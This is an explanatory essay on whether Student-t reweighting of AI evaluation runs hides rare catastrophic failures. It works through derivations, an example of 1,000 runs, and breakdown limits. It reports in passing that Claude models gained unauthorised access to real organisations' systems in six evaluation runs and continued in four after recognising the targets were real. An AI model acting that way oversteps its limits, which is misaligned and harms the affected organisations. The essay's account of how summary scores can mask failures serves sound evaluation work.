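# Does Student-t reweighting of evaluation runs hide rare catastrophic failures?

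## Evaluation runs, outliers and what a summary score can measure

Developers and outside evaluators test an AI system by running it many times on set tasks, scoring each attempt and summarizing the scores in one or two numbers, usually a plain average. In Student-t reweighting, the analyst instead models the scores with Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve, and attempts whose scores lie far from the rest get very little weight. Statisticians like the method because a few extreme scores cannot pull the result away from the bulk of the data. In a safety evaluation, though, the extreme scores may be from attempts in which the system did something disastrous, so it matters whether the method hides them.

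### Runs, harm scores and residuals

A run is one complete attempt by an AI system at one evaluation task, with its transcript and score. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and defines three related terms. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including the system's reasoning and tool use. The grader, which scores the attempt, can be code, another AI model with a rubric, or a person. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent (an AI system that acts through software tools over many steps) may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

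A harm score is a number that a grader gives to a run, with higher numbers meaning worse harm. Papers use different scales. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to look for broken rules in each run and score the worst violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on the safety of robot agents, uses a yes-or-no score and counts a run that does harm as harmful even if the robot also finished its task.

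A catastrophic failure is a run whose outcome would be unacceptable even if it happened very rarely. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines it more strictly, as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Serious failures can happen without an attacker or a malicious request. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to set up a login account with restricted rights. The agent switched on password logins for the whole machine, which left it open to more kinds of attack. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the machine, so evaluators have good reason to fix the threshold for catastrophe before looking at any scores.

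After an analyst fits a statistical model to the scores, each run has a residual, which is its score minus the value the model predicts. If the model predicts 5, a run that scored 7 has a residual of 2 and a run that scored 95 has a residual of 90. An outlier is an observation far from most of the data. The tail is the part of the distribution that holds the rare, extreme scores. A score can be an outlier or fall in the tail whether it is an error or a real result.

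### Why runs of one system differ

A language model picks each next token (a word or a piece of one) from a list of probabilities, usually with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. In practice, output still varies at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs in which coding agents each attempted the same 500 software-repair tasks ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's worst and best repetitions. One agent at temperature 0 solved 19.8% of the tasks on its worst repetition and 25.2% on its best.

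Runs of the same task differ because of rounding in the arithmetic, the way a server batches requests, and the timing of tools. Two transcripts often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and since each later step builds on the earlier ones, the agent can end up with different strategies. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, accidentally confirms this variation. Two of its experiments included the same first attempt by the same model at the same tasks, at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks passed in one experiment but failed in the other.

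Harmful behaviour also varies, but further out in the tail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful answer, and an evaluator who stopped at one answer would have missed almost all of them.

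### Outliers and the methods that resist them

Many strange scores come from faults outside the system under test, such as a tool that crashes halfway through a run, a corrupted file or a grader that is wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after staff fixed the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software harness. Graders can also give scores that are too high. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited a data-extraction test whose scorer checked the form of a submission but not its content. Invented records scored 0.987, exactly the same as the correct records, and an empty file with tidy accompanying documents scored 0.648.

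Statisticians met this problem long before AI evaluation. A standard teaching example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, two of which are far too low. Removing those two raises the average from 26.2 to 27.75, in the data set's own units. It raises the trimmed mean, which drops the top and bottom tenth of the values before averaging, only from 27.43 to 27.67. If a clerk had copied the lowest value, −44, as −1000, the average would have dropped to 11.73, but the trimmed mean would not have changed.

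A summary is robust if a small share of extreme observations cannot move it far. The median is robust, and so is the centre of a fitted Student-t model. The t model assumes heavy tails, which make an occasional extreme value unsurprising, so one such value is weak evidence about where the centre lies.

All of this made sense for Newcomb because light has one speed, so a wild reading was evidence about his apparatus. An AI system has no single true harm score that its runs approximate with error. Its runs vary partly because the system's own behavior varies, and the most extreme runs may be what the evaluator set out to find. Robust methods still suit AI evaluation when the outliers come from crashed tools and bad graders, but the original justification no longer applies when they are real failures.

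An outlier can be both a setup error and a real failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 that the company reviewed, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. The setup was faulty because the prompt told the models they had no internet access when they did. But the break-ins were real, and in four of the six runs the model recognised that its target was real and carried on. An analyst who excluded those runs as setup errors would have discarded the most important results in the data.

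### What an evaluator may want to know

How good a summary score is depends on the target quantity, which is the fact about the system that the evaluator wants to estimate. At least six quantities could be the target, and they inform different decisions.

The median and the centre of a robust fit both estimate the typical run, which is what a user can expect on an ordinary day. The typical run is the right target for choosing between two systems for routine work, or for checking whether an update has changed everyday behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training AI systems by reward, relays the advice to use robust measures such as the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) when an experiment has only a few repetitions. For safety-critical tasks, the same passage also recommends worst-case and tail measures.

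The mean score multiplied by the number of runs gives the sum of all the scores, so the mean suits decisions in which many small amounts add up, such as setting a budget for correcting minor mistakes.

Mean harm often differs from the mean score. A score of 95 is nineteen times a score of 5, but the harm it represents may be a million times greater. To estimate mean harm, an evaluator has to measure severity in real units, such as money lost or records exposed. Suppose an ordinary slip costs $1 and one run in 200 costs $1 million. The mean cost is then about $5,000 a run, almost all of it from the rare runs. This figure is useful to an insurer, or to anyone weighing a system's benefits against its damage. Rabanser and colleagues compute a version of it by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations. But on their scale, a system with minor violations in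 8% of runs and one with severe violations in 2% both get 0.02, although few people would treat the two systems alike. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports give both the frequency and the severity of errors, and it keeps its own measures separate instead of combining them.

The average of the worst tenth of runs measures how bad the bad runs are. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) defines it as the mean of all scores above the 90th percentile; in finance it is called tail value-at-risk or conditional value-at-risk. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found that one small model had a mean toxicity of 0.0027 and a worst-tenth average of 0.0206, nearly eight times as high. The worst-tenth average can help someone plan for bad runs, for instance when deciding how much human review to pay for, and it can distinguish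 two systems with equal means. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs makes up only a thousandth of the worst tenth, so it will barely change even this average unless the harm scale gives it an enormous value.

Some evaluators report the worst run. In the test that Zhang and colleagues repaired, where higher scores are better, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by mean score but had a worst score of 0.00, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. The worst result tends to get worse with more runs, so it is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

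The failure rate is the probability that a run, drawn from a stated set of inputs and conditions, is a catastrophic failure. The simplest estimate is the number of harmful runs divided by the total number of runs. *LEASH* uses this as its main measure. The failure rate is the natural measure for deciding whether to release a system, since a regulator or a company can set a maximum and compare the estimate with it. The rate depends on which inputs are used. The Alignment Research Center defines it as a probability over a particular distribution of inputs, and a rate measured on friendly test prompts may not hold for hostile users.

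The last quantity is the chance of at least one failure in n uses, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if each use fails independently with probability p. This is the quantity to use when deciding how widely to deploy a system. It can be high even when p is low, so an operator with forty users could reasonably accept a failure rate that an operator with forty million could reasonably reject. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That gives an average of one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, because some days have two or more and others have none.

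### A thousand runs with five failures

A hypothetical set of 1,000 runs of one system illustrates the effect of each summary. Each run has a harm score from 0 to 100. The scores of 995 runs are roughly normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, so about 95% of them lie between 1 and 9. The other five runs are catastrophic failures, and each scores 95.

The mean is (995 × 5 + 5 × 95) / 1,000 = 5.45. The median is about 5. The failure rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%.

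Real data are seldom this clean. Here, no scores fall between those of the ordinary runs and those of the catastrophic failures, the grader has scored every run correctly, and the failures are far more common than six in 141,006. The failures are therefore about as easy to see as they will ever be for anyone who plots the scores.

### Three positions on reweighting

Suppose an evaluator fits a Student-t model to these scores and publishes the fitted centre, which is close to 5. Has the evaluator hidden the five failures?

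One position is that Student-t reweighting does hide rare catastrophic failures. A system that has them gets practically the same score as one that never fails, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell the safe system from the dangerous one. This follows from the method's purpose, which is to keep extreme runs from affecting the score. The word "robust" may also mislead readers outside statistics, because it sounds like a promise about the system.

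Defenders of the method reply that the mean hides the failures too, since a mean of 5.45 could just as well come from a system whose runs all cluster around 5.45 and which has never hurt anyone. They think the problem is relying on any single central number, and that replacing the t model with an average doesn't fix it. This view has good support. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would obscure a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Yet Zhou observes that almost every benchmark of safety or quality reports a mean. Critics of the method can answer that the mean at least rises whenever failures become more frequent or more severe, so someone who tracks it from one version to the next has a chance of noticing.

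The remaining position is that a robust fit makes failures easier to find. Extreme scores shift the ordinary mean and inflate the standard deviation, which makes a moderately bad run, such as one that scored 20, look less unusual than it is. Statisticians call this masking. A t model fits the bulk of the runs, so failures get large residuals and small weights, and an analyst can sort the runs by weight and read the transcripts of those with the lowest.

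That defence holds only if someone reads the transcripts. The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed dated from April 2026, but the company did not find them until late July, when a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to go back through its transcripts. The defence also requires the harm score to register the failure. A grader that checks only whether an agent completed its task can give a disastrous run an ordinary score, which leaves no large residual to find.

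## Fitting the t model and reading its weights

Critics and defenders of reweighting disagree about whether the weight that a t fit gives to each run hides failures or exposes them. This weight follows from the formula for the t distribution in a few lines of calculus, and the five failures among the thousand runs illustrate its effect.

The method builds on two earlier papers. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), Peter Huber assumed that most of the data are normal and a small share are contaminated, and found estimators between the mean and the median that perform best under the worst contamination. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first general mathematical definition of a model that is only approximately right. In 1989 Lange, Little and Taylor proposed replacing the normal distribution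 with the t distribution in a wide range of statistical models. Branco (2026), in *On the robustness of the skew-t model*, counts their paper among the oldest references on using the t distribution for robustness to outliers.

### From the density to the weight

Write y for a run's score, μ for the location, σ for the scale and r = y − μ for the residual. The t density is

f(y) = (C / σ) × (1 + r²/(νσ²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

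where C depends only on ν and makes the total probability equal 1. As ν grows, the curve approaches the normal curve. With a small ν the density falls slowly in the tails, roughly as 1/r^(ν+1), whereas the normal density falls exponentially in r².

To fit the model by maximum likelihood, the analyst looks for the values of μ and σ that make the observed scores most probable. That means maximizing the sum, over all runs, of

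log f(y) = constant − log σ − ((ν+1)/2) × log(1 + r²/(νσ²)).

Sumarni, Sadik and colleagues (2017), in *Robustness of location estimators under t-distributions*, go through the next step in detail. The derivative of one run's term with respect to μ is

(ν+1) r / (νσ² + r²) = w r / σ², with w = (ν+1) / (ν + r²/σ²).

At the best-fitting μ, these derivatives sum to zero, so Σ w r = 0. The fitted location is therefore a weighted mean of the scores, μ = Σ w y / Σ w. In the normal model, the derivative is r/σ², so every weight is 1 and the fitted location is the ordinary mean.

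With ν = 4, a run at the centre has weight 5/4 = 1.25, the largest possible. A run two scale units away has weight 5/8, and a run ten scale units away has weight 5/104, or about 0.05. Far from the centre, the weight falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance. The weight depends only on distance, so if the scale has room in both directions, an extremely good run gets the same small weight as a disastrous run equally far from the centre.

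### A hidden precision for every run

Building the t distribution out of normal distributions leads to the same weight and makes the model's assumptions easier to judge. Peel and McLachlan (2000) do this in *Robust mixture modelling using the t distribution*, and Scheffler (2008) works out the single-variable version in *A Derivation of the EM Updates for Finding the Maximum Likelihood Parameter*.

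Suppose each run has a hidden precision u, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1. Given u, the score is normal with centre μ and variance σ²/u. A run with u near 1 has variance close to σ², while a run with u near 0 can score very far from μ. Averaging over the possible values of u gives exactly the t distribution.

A large residual r is evidence that the run's hidden precision u is small. Given r, u has a gamma distribution with shape (ν+1)/2 and rate (ν + r²/σ²)/2. The run's weight is the mean of this distribution, which is the shape divided by the rate, or (ν+1)/(ν + r²/σ²).

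This interpretation suits measurements like Newcomb's, but it is hard to believe for a run in which an agent wiped a database. In the worked example, a failure that scores 95 has an expected precision of about 0.0018, or a standard deviation of about 40 points. The model therefore treats the failure as a very noisy measurement of a system whose true score is 5.

Sumarni and colleagues fit a t model with ν = 4 to the harvests of 67 onion farmers, most of whom brought in about a ton. One farmer, who had also used far more pesticide than most, brought in 6.5 tons. The estimated yield per kilogram of pesticide was 1.077 tons under the normal model and 1.019 under the t model, and the two fitted lines coincided once the researchers removed that farmer. The t model would have given the farmer's data the same weight whether the 6.5 tons was a real harvest or a typing error.

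### The algorithm

The weights depend on μ and σ, which in turn depend on the weights, so no formula gives the answer directly. Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) gets there by alternating between them:

1. Choose ν. Set μ to the median of the scores, and σ to 1.483 times the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The factor 1.483 makes σ match the standard deviation when the data are normal.
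2. Compute each run's residual r = y − μ and its weight w = (ν+1)/(ν + r²/σ²).
3. Replace μ with the weighted mean Σ w y / Σ w.
4. Replace σ² with Σ w (y − μ)² / n, using the new μ, where n is the number of runs.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when μ and σ no longer change. Keep the final weights.

Lucas starts from the same median and MAD in *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*. Steps 2 to 4 are one round of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which calculates the expected values of the hidden precisions and then fits the model as if those were the true values. No round can make the fit worse. Peel and McLachlan mention that dividing by Σ w instead of n in step 4 reaches the same answer in fewer rounds.

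The two divisors agree at the end because the average weight is then exactly 1, as *Alternatives to the EM Algorithm for ML-Estimation of Location, Scatter Matrix* (Hasannasab, Hertrich and colleagues, 2019) shows. For a single score, the definition of w gives νw + w r²/σ² = ν + 1 for every run. When step 4 has settled, w r²/σ² averages 1 over the runs, so ν times the average weight equals ν, and the average weight is 1. An analyst can therefore compare any weight with 1. A run with weight 0.5, for example, counts half as much as the average run.

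The same equation shows that the fit can fail when many harm scores are exactly 0. In the average of w r²/σ², no run's term can exceed ν + 1, which is 5 when ν = 4. If more than four fifths of the runs score exactly 0, as may well happen when most runs do no harm, the remaining runs cannot bring the average up to 1, however far their scores are from 0. The scale then shrinks towards zero with each round, and so does the weight of every run that did any harm.

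The starting scale can fail even sooner, because the MAD is zero whenever more than half the scores are identical. Musambi and Fokoué (2026), in *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines*, had this problem with records of medicine distribution in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 79.6% of the values of one outcome were exactly 100%. Their MAD-based limit on residuals fell to 0.02 percentage points, and the resulting standard error was implausibly small. Their software now switches to the mean absolute deviation when the MAD is less than 5% of it. An evaluator with many tied scores needs a similar safeguard or a different model.

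### The thousand runs, fitted

The worked example has no ties and uses ν = 4. The figures below use the exact normal curve for the 995 ordinary runs. In a random sample, the location would typically differ by about 0.06.

The median of all 1,000 scores is 5.013, slightly above 5 because the five failures shift the middle of the sorted list up by two or three places. The MAD is 1.357, which gives a starting scale of 2.01. The failures lie 89.99/2.01 ≈ 44.7 scale units from the centre, so each has weight 5/(4 + 44.7²) ≈ 0.0025.

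In step 3, all the weights add up to about 1,050, and the new location is 5.004. In step 4, the ordinary runs contribute about 3,141 to the weighted sum of squares and the five failures about 101. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives σ² = 3.24, so σ = 1.80. Because σ is now smaller, the failures are further from the location in units of σ, and their weights fall again in the next round.

| Round | Location μ | Scale σ | Failures' distance in scale units | Weight of each failure |
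|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.013 | 2.01 | 44.7 | 0.00249 |
| 1 | 5.004 | 1.80 | 50.0 | 0.00200 |
| 2 | 5.002 | 1.73 | 52.0 | 0.00185 |
| Final | 5.001 | 1.69 | 53.3 | 0.00176 |

The scale settles at 1.69 to two decimals by the fifth round. An average run then counts about 570 times as much as a catastrophic failure. All five failures together have a weight of 0.009 out of a total of 1,000. They raise the location by about 0.001, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary mean.

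Someone who reads only the location learns nothing about the failures, and its small standard error can mislead them further. That standard error is about 0.06 here, by the formula that Sumarni and colleagues give for the variance of the location. The mean of the same scores has a standard error of 0.21, because the failures inflate the standard deviation from 2 to 6.65. A report of 5.00 ± 0.06 looks more trustworthy than one of 5.45 ± 0.21, but it is a more precise estimate only of the typical run's score.

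The weights make the failures easy to spot. The most extreme of the 995 ordinary runs will have a weight of around 0.26, while the failures have weights of 0.0018. The mean and standard deviation can also mask outliers, as defenders of the t model warn. If one more run had scored 20, it would be 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is unremarkable among a thousand runs. In the t fit, it would lie nearly nine scale units from the center, with a weight of 0.06.

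The fitted curve still describes the failures poorly. Under a t distribution with ν = 4 and this scale, a run has about a 4 in 10 million chance of scoring as far above the centre as the failures did, but 1 in 200 runs in the data did so. The heavy tails keep these five scores from distorting the fit, but they don't make the curve a reliable way to estimate the failure rate.

### How hard one run can pull

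The influence function measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data sits at a chosen value. Branco describes a simple version, which is the difference between the estimate computed with an extra observation and the estimate computed without it. For the mean, influence is the residual, so a run twice as far away has twice the influence, without limit. For the location of a t model, influence is proportional to w r, the weight times the residual.

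As a run moves away from the centre, r grows and w shrinks. Their product, w r, is the run's pull on the fitted location, and it rises at first. Its derivative has the same sign as ν − r²/σ², so the pull peaks when the residual equals σ√ν and then declines towards zero. In the example, the peak is 1.69 × 2 = 3.4 points above the centre, at a score of about 8.4. An ordinary, slightly bad run with that score raises the fitted location more than a run with any other score.

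Huber's method lies between the two. Its pull equals the residual up to a chosen distance and stays constant beyond it. Statisticians usually set the distance at 1.345 scale units, which keeps about 95% of the mean's efficiency on normal data. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) groups Huber's method with the median as estimators whose pull never shrinks as residuals grow, and contrasts them with "redescending" estimators such as Tukey's, whose pull drops to exactly zero past a cutoff. The t model's pull also shrinks for large residuals but never reaches zero.

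In the table, Huber's method uses the starting scale of 2.01, so its cap is 2.7 points.

| Score of the run | Pull on the mean | Pull in Huber's method | Pull in the t fit, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.85 |
| 8.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.11 |
| 20 | 15 | 2.7 | 0.91 |
| 95 | 90 | 2.7 | 0.16 |

A run that scores 95 has about as much influence on the t location as a run that scores 5.13. Huber's method gives a centre of about 5.02 for these data, so the failures barely affect it either, but with Huber's method a failure always has at least as much influence as a mild slip.

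Critics can fairly say that the t location ignores the severity of rare failures and, because an outlier's pull declines past the peak, even improves slightly as they get worse. If the five failures had scored 20 instead of 95, the t location would be 5.0065. When they worsen to 95, it falls to 5.0011, which is a better score, though the change is too small for anyone to notice. The mean rises from 5.075 to 5.45, and Huber's centre doesn't move. This holds only while failures are rare, because a large enough share of them overwhelms the fit.

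### Fixing ν or estimating it

So far we have set ν to 4 without justifying it. Musambi and Fokoué use the same value, and *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) gives a reason for it. In that paper's test with a single outlier, models with ν around 4 resisted the outlier almost as well as one with ν = 1, and they stay closer to the normal model, which helps when the other data are normal. The t location is only slightly less precise than the mean on normal data. When Lucas simulated samples of 25 normal observations, the mean varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.205, and the t location with ν = 5 varied by 0.213. When one observation in ten came from a much wider distribution, the standard deviation was 0.206 for the mean and 0.081 for the t location.

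With ν fixed, far-off failures still affect the scale. Peel and McLachlan note that as an observation moves to infinity, its effect on the location goes to zero but its effect on the scale only levels off. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) calls this "partial robustness". In the example the effect is easy to miss, because the failures raise the fitted scale only from 1.66 to 1.69. The effect also depends almost entirely on the number of failures, since each one contributes close to the maximum of 5 to the average in step 4, whether it scores 60 or 95.

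The alternative is to estimate ν from the data along with μ and σ. Lucas showed that an outlier's influence on the estimate of ν is then unbounded, because the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ν contains the term log(1 + r²/(νσ²)), which grows without limit as the residual r grows. Its influence on the estimate of σ is also unbounded, because the estimates of ν and σ depend on each other. But if the distribution is symmetric, the estimate of μ does not depend on errors in the other two, and its influence function stays bounded.

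Large outliers lower the estimates of both ν and σ, because a narrow curve with heavy tails fits a tight cluster and a few distant points better than a wide normal curve does. Branco finds the same for a skewed version of the t model. Adding five outliers to 100 simulated observations lowered the estimate of ν from 2.17 to 1.24 and the scale from 0.82 to 0.51.

In the worked example, the 995 scores without the failures are normal, so the best-fitting ν is infinite and the scale is 2.00. With the five failures included, maximum likelihood gives ν ≈ 3.7 and a scale of 1.67, while the location remains 5.001. A single failure among the thousand would lower ν to about 7. The failures therefore clearly change ν even when they don't noticeably change the location, and readers can see this if the evaluator estimates ν and publishes it.

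The fitted ν is hard to interpret on its own. A value of 3.7 could come from five catastrophes, five crashed tools or scores that are moderately heavy-tailed throughout. Because of the logarithm, ν also falls slowly as failures become more severe. If the harm scale had no ceiling and the five failures scored 950, ν would fall only to about 2.8. Lucas makes a similar distinction. Outliers will mislead an analyst who treats ν as a true property of the underlying distribution, but an analyst who only wants to detect outliers need not worry that ν is sensitive to them. That sensitivity is useful to a safety evaluator, because a low ν is a reason to read transcripts.

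Fixing ν and estimating it give similarly accurate estimates of location. Lucas proved that estimating ν can make the standard error of the location unboundedly sensitive to outliers when the bulk of the data does not follow a t distribution. But this sensitivity grows so slowly that in simulations estimating ν did about as well as fixing it, or better. Lange, Little and Taylor advised fixing ν in small samples and estimating it in large ones. Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Regression with Student's T* that estimating ν gave errors close to those of the best fixed value in regressions with 100 observations, three coefficients and several kinds of outliers.

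Ng and colleagues also found that estimating ν can fail when a model has many coefficients for the number of observations. With 100 observations, the search for ν failed in about 3.4% of simulations with 40 coefficients and about two thirds of those with 60. The answer was sometimes unreliable even when the software reported success. A model with many coefficients can fit the extreme values closely, which shrinks their residuals. An evaluator who gives each task its own coefficient and runs each task only a few times is in the same position, and would do better to set ν in advance than to estimate it.

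Lucas's result that the location estimate has bounded influence when ν is estimated assumes symmetry. Harm scores are often skewed, with most near zero and a long upper tail, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. The t location also stops estimating the mean. In Lucas's example of a skewed distribution with mean 0, the t location converges to −0.506 with ν = 5 and −0.773 with ν = 1, while the median converges to −0.614. Each of these can describe a typical value, but changing ν on skewed scores changes the quantity being estimated. Two published t scores are therefore comparable only if their authors state how they chose ν.

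## Working out when reweighting removes failures from the score

In the worked example, five catastrophic failures among 1,000 runs raise the t location by only 0.001. They have little effect because they are few and score far from the other runs. They also all lie on the bad side, so the location is below the mean. Each of these conditions has a measurable limit, so an evaluator who knows the limits can tell in advance whether a t score will reflect failures.

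### How far away a failure has to be

A failure's effect on the t location shrinks as its score moves further from the centre, while its effect on the mean keeps growing. If the five failures had scored 12 instead of 95, they would have raised the mean by 0.035 and the t location by 0.012, about a third as much. At a score of 20, the t location moves 9% as much as the mean, and at 95 it moves 0.25% as much. Reweighting therefore suppresses failures gradually, but the suppression is already severe at 15 points from the centre when the ordinary runs have a standard deviation of 2.

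If a harm scale scores catastrophes far above ordinary slips to reflect how much worse they are, the Student-t fit discounts them more heavily.

### Why it matters that failures lie on one side

If five more runs had scored −85, as far below 5 as the failures are above it, the mean and the t location would both be 5. Dudley, Sidenko and Wang (2008), in *Differentiability of M-functionals of location and scatter based on t likelihoods*, note that the t location of any symmetric distribution is its centre of symmetry. The mean, where it exists, is the same point. For samples with outliers, *Occasionally Misspecified* (2023) finds that robust estimates are consistent when both the clean data and the contamination are symmetric, and warns that they may not be when the data are asymmetric.

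Harm scores lack this balance because the scale stops at 0, so no run can be good enough to offset a disaster. Other kinds of data have the same problem. Azzalini and Genton (2008) point out in *Robust Likelihood Methods Based on the Skew-t and Related Distributions* that most studies of robustness assume symmetric errors, although outliers in real data are often asymmetric.

With one-sided failures, the mean and the t location solve different equations. The mean is the value m at which the average of the residuals y − m is zero. In the example, the 995 ordinary runs lie on average 0.45 below the mean of 5.45 and the five failures lie 89.55 above it, so the residuals on each side total about 448. The t location is the value at which the weighted residuals average zero. The failures have such small weights that they contribute very little to that average, so the t location is 5.001, close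 to the average of the ordinary runs.

More runs do not close this gap, because the mean and the t location solve different equations. If the failure rate stays at 0.5%, the mean converges to 5.45 and the t location to 5.00. The standard error of the t location falls from about 0.06 with 1,000 runs to about 0.006 with 100,000, so the 0.45 gap grows from about seven standard errors to about seventy.

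Research on Huber's method has reached the same conclusion. *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression* (2020) proves that with a fixed cutoff the fit may never reach the mean, even with infinite data and a perfectly chosen model. *Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) attributes the bias to using a robust method when errors are asymmetric. To correct this, it lets the cutoff grow with the sample size, so the method becomes less robust as data accumulate. *A New Perspective on Robust M-Estimation* (2017) also lets the cutoff grow, because it estimates the mean of data that may be both skewed and heavy-tailed.

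The equivalent remedy in a t model is to raise ν, which brings the curve closer to the normal, but ν must be very large to help. Even with ν = 100, where many analysts would treat the t distribution as normal, the location in the worked example is only 5.04.

This doesn't make the t location wrong in itself. Lucas, in *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, says that robust estimators "just estimate a different quantity" when the errors are asymmetric, and that the analyst has to decide which quantity is of interest. His simulations show how much error the wrong choice can cause. In 400 samples of 25 observations from a skewed distribution with mean 0, the t location with ν = 5 varied less than the sample mean, with a standard deviation of 0.360 against 0.400, but it averaged −0.370. Counting both bias and variation, its typical error as an estimate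 of the mean was about 0.52, which is larger than the sample mean's.

### How common failures can become before the fit gives way

A large enough cluster of failures overwhelms the t fit. When the analyst estimates σ together with μ, step 4 of the algorithm makes w r²/σ² average 1 over the runs once the algorithm converges. That condition determines how large the cluster must be to overwhelm the fit.

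Now let a share ε of the runs be failures, and move them further and further away while σ stays bounded. Each failure's term approaches ν + 1, so together the failures contribute ε(ν + 1) to the average. The ordinary runs contribute something positive. The total can equal 1 only if ε(ν + 1) is less than 1, which means

ε < 1/(ν + 1).

For ν = 4 the limit is 20%. If failures make up a larger share, no bounded σ satisfies the equation, so σ must grow with the distance to the failures. The failures are then no longer far away relative to σ, so they regain weight and pull the location towards them.

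This argument shows that the fit breaks down above the limit, and Dümbgen and Tyler, in *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals*, prove that it does not break down below it. For smoothly distributed data in q dimensions, they find that the breakdown point, the share of bad data that can carry the estimates arbitrarily far, is 1/(q + ν), which is 1/(1 + ν) for a single harm score. In a report first written in 1986, *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014), Tyler had already derived the limit for a scale fitted around a known centre, also by sending a cluster of identical points to infinity.

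The choice of ν therefore sets the largest share of failures the fit can absorb, which is 50% for ν = 1, 10% for ν = 9 and about 1% for ν = 100. That explains why ν = 100 did so little in the worked example, where only 0.5% of runs fail. The 50% figure agrees with *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators*, which finds that the t model with ν = 1 has the highest breakdown point of its class. When an analyst estimates ν from the data, the limit is not fixed, because outliers lower the estimate of ν and so raise the limit, 1/(ν + 1).

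On a scale that ends at 100, failure scores cannot grow without limit, and the fit breaks down gradually. In the table, the ordinary runs have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, as in the worked example, and the share of runs that score 95 increases.

| Share of runs that fail | Mean | t location, ν = 4 | Fitted scale σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.45 | 5.00 | 1.69 |
| 5% | 9.50 | 5.01 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 14.0 | 5.04 | 2.54 |
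| 15% | 18.5 | 5.13 | 3.73 |
| 19% | 22.1 | 5.59 | 7.4 |
| 25% | 27.5 | 12.7 | 25 |

A system that ends one run in ten in catastrophe gets a t score of 5.04, compared with 5.00 for a system that never fails. Failures therefore don't have to be very rare for reweighting to hide them. With the usual ν = 4, they barely affect the score until they are so common that an evaluator would notice them by reading a dozen transcripts.

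Even past the limit, the t location lags behind the mean. If the ordinary runs are packed tightly compared with the distance D to the failures, the two fitting equations have a simple solution. For ν above 1 and a failure share between 1/(ν + 1) and one half, the location lies above the ordinary runs by

D × ((ν + 1)ε − 1)/(ν − 1).

At 25% failures this gives 22.5/3 = 7.5 points, close to the 7.7 in the table, while the mean rises by 22.5 points. The two are equal only when half of all runs fail.

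The fitted scale reacts much earlier than the location. At 10% failures, the scale is already 50% larger than with none, but the location has hardly moved. This excess is a bias, so more data does not remove it. In a simulation with ν = 3 and a true scale of 1, *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) reports that the t estimate of scale had a typical error of about 0.16 under contamination, even with 1,000 observations. *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) reports that outliers raised the mean squared error of the t scale from 0.02 to about 0.3 in simulated samples of 30. An unexplained rise in σ between versions of a system is therefore worth investigating, even if the t score is flat.

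Fixing the scale beforehand changes the limit. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* considers redescending estimators, such as Tukey's, with a preset scale. Their estimates stay bounded as long as good observations make up somewhat more than half of the data, and they tolerate more outliers when the preset scale is too large, as the MAD usually is in contaminated data. An evaluator who fixes the scale from the MAD and then applies such an estimator may drop failures from the score even when they are a minority much larger than 20%.

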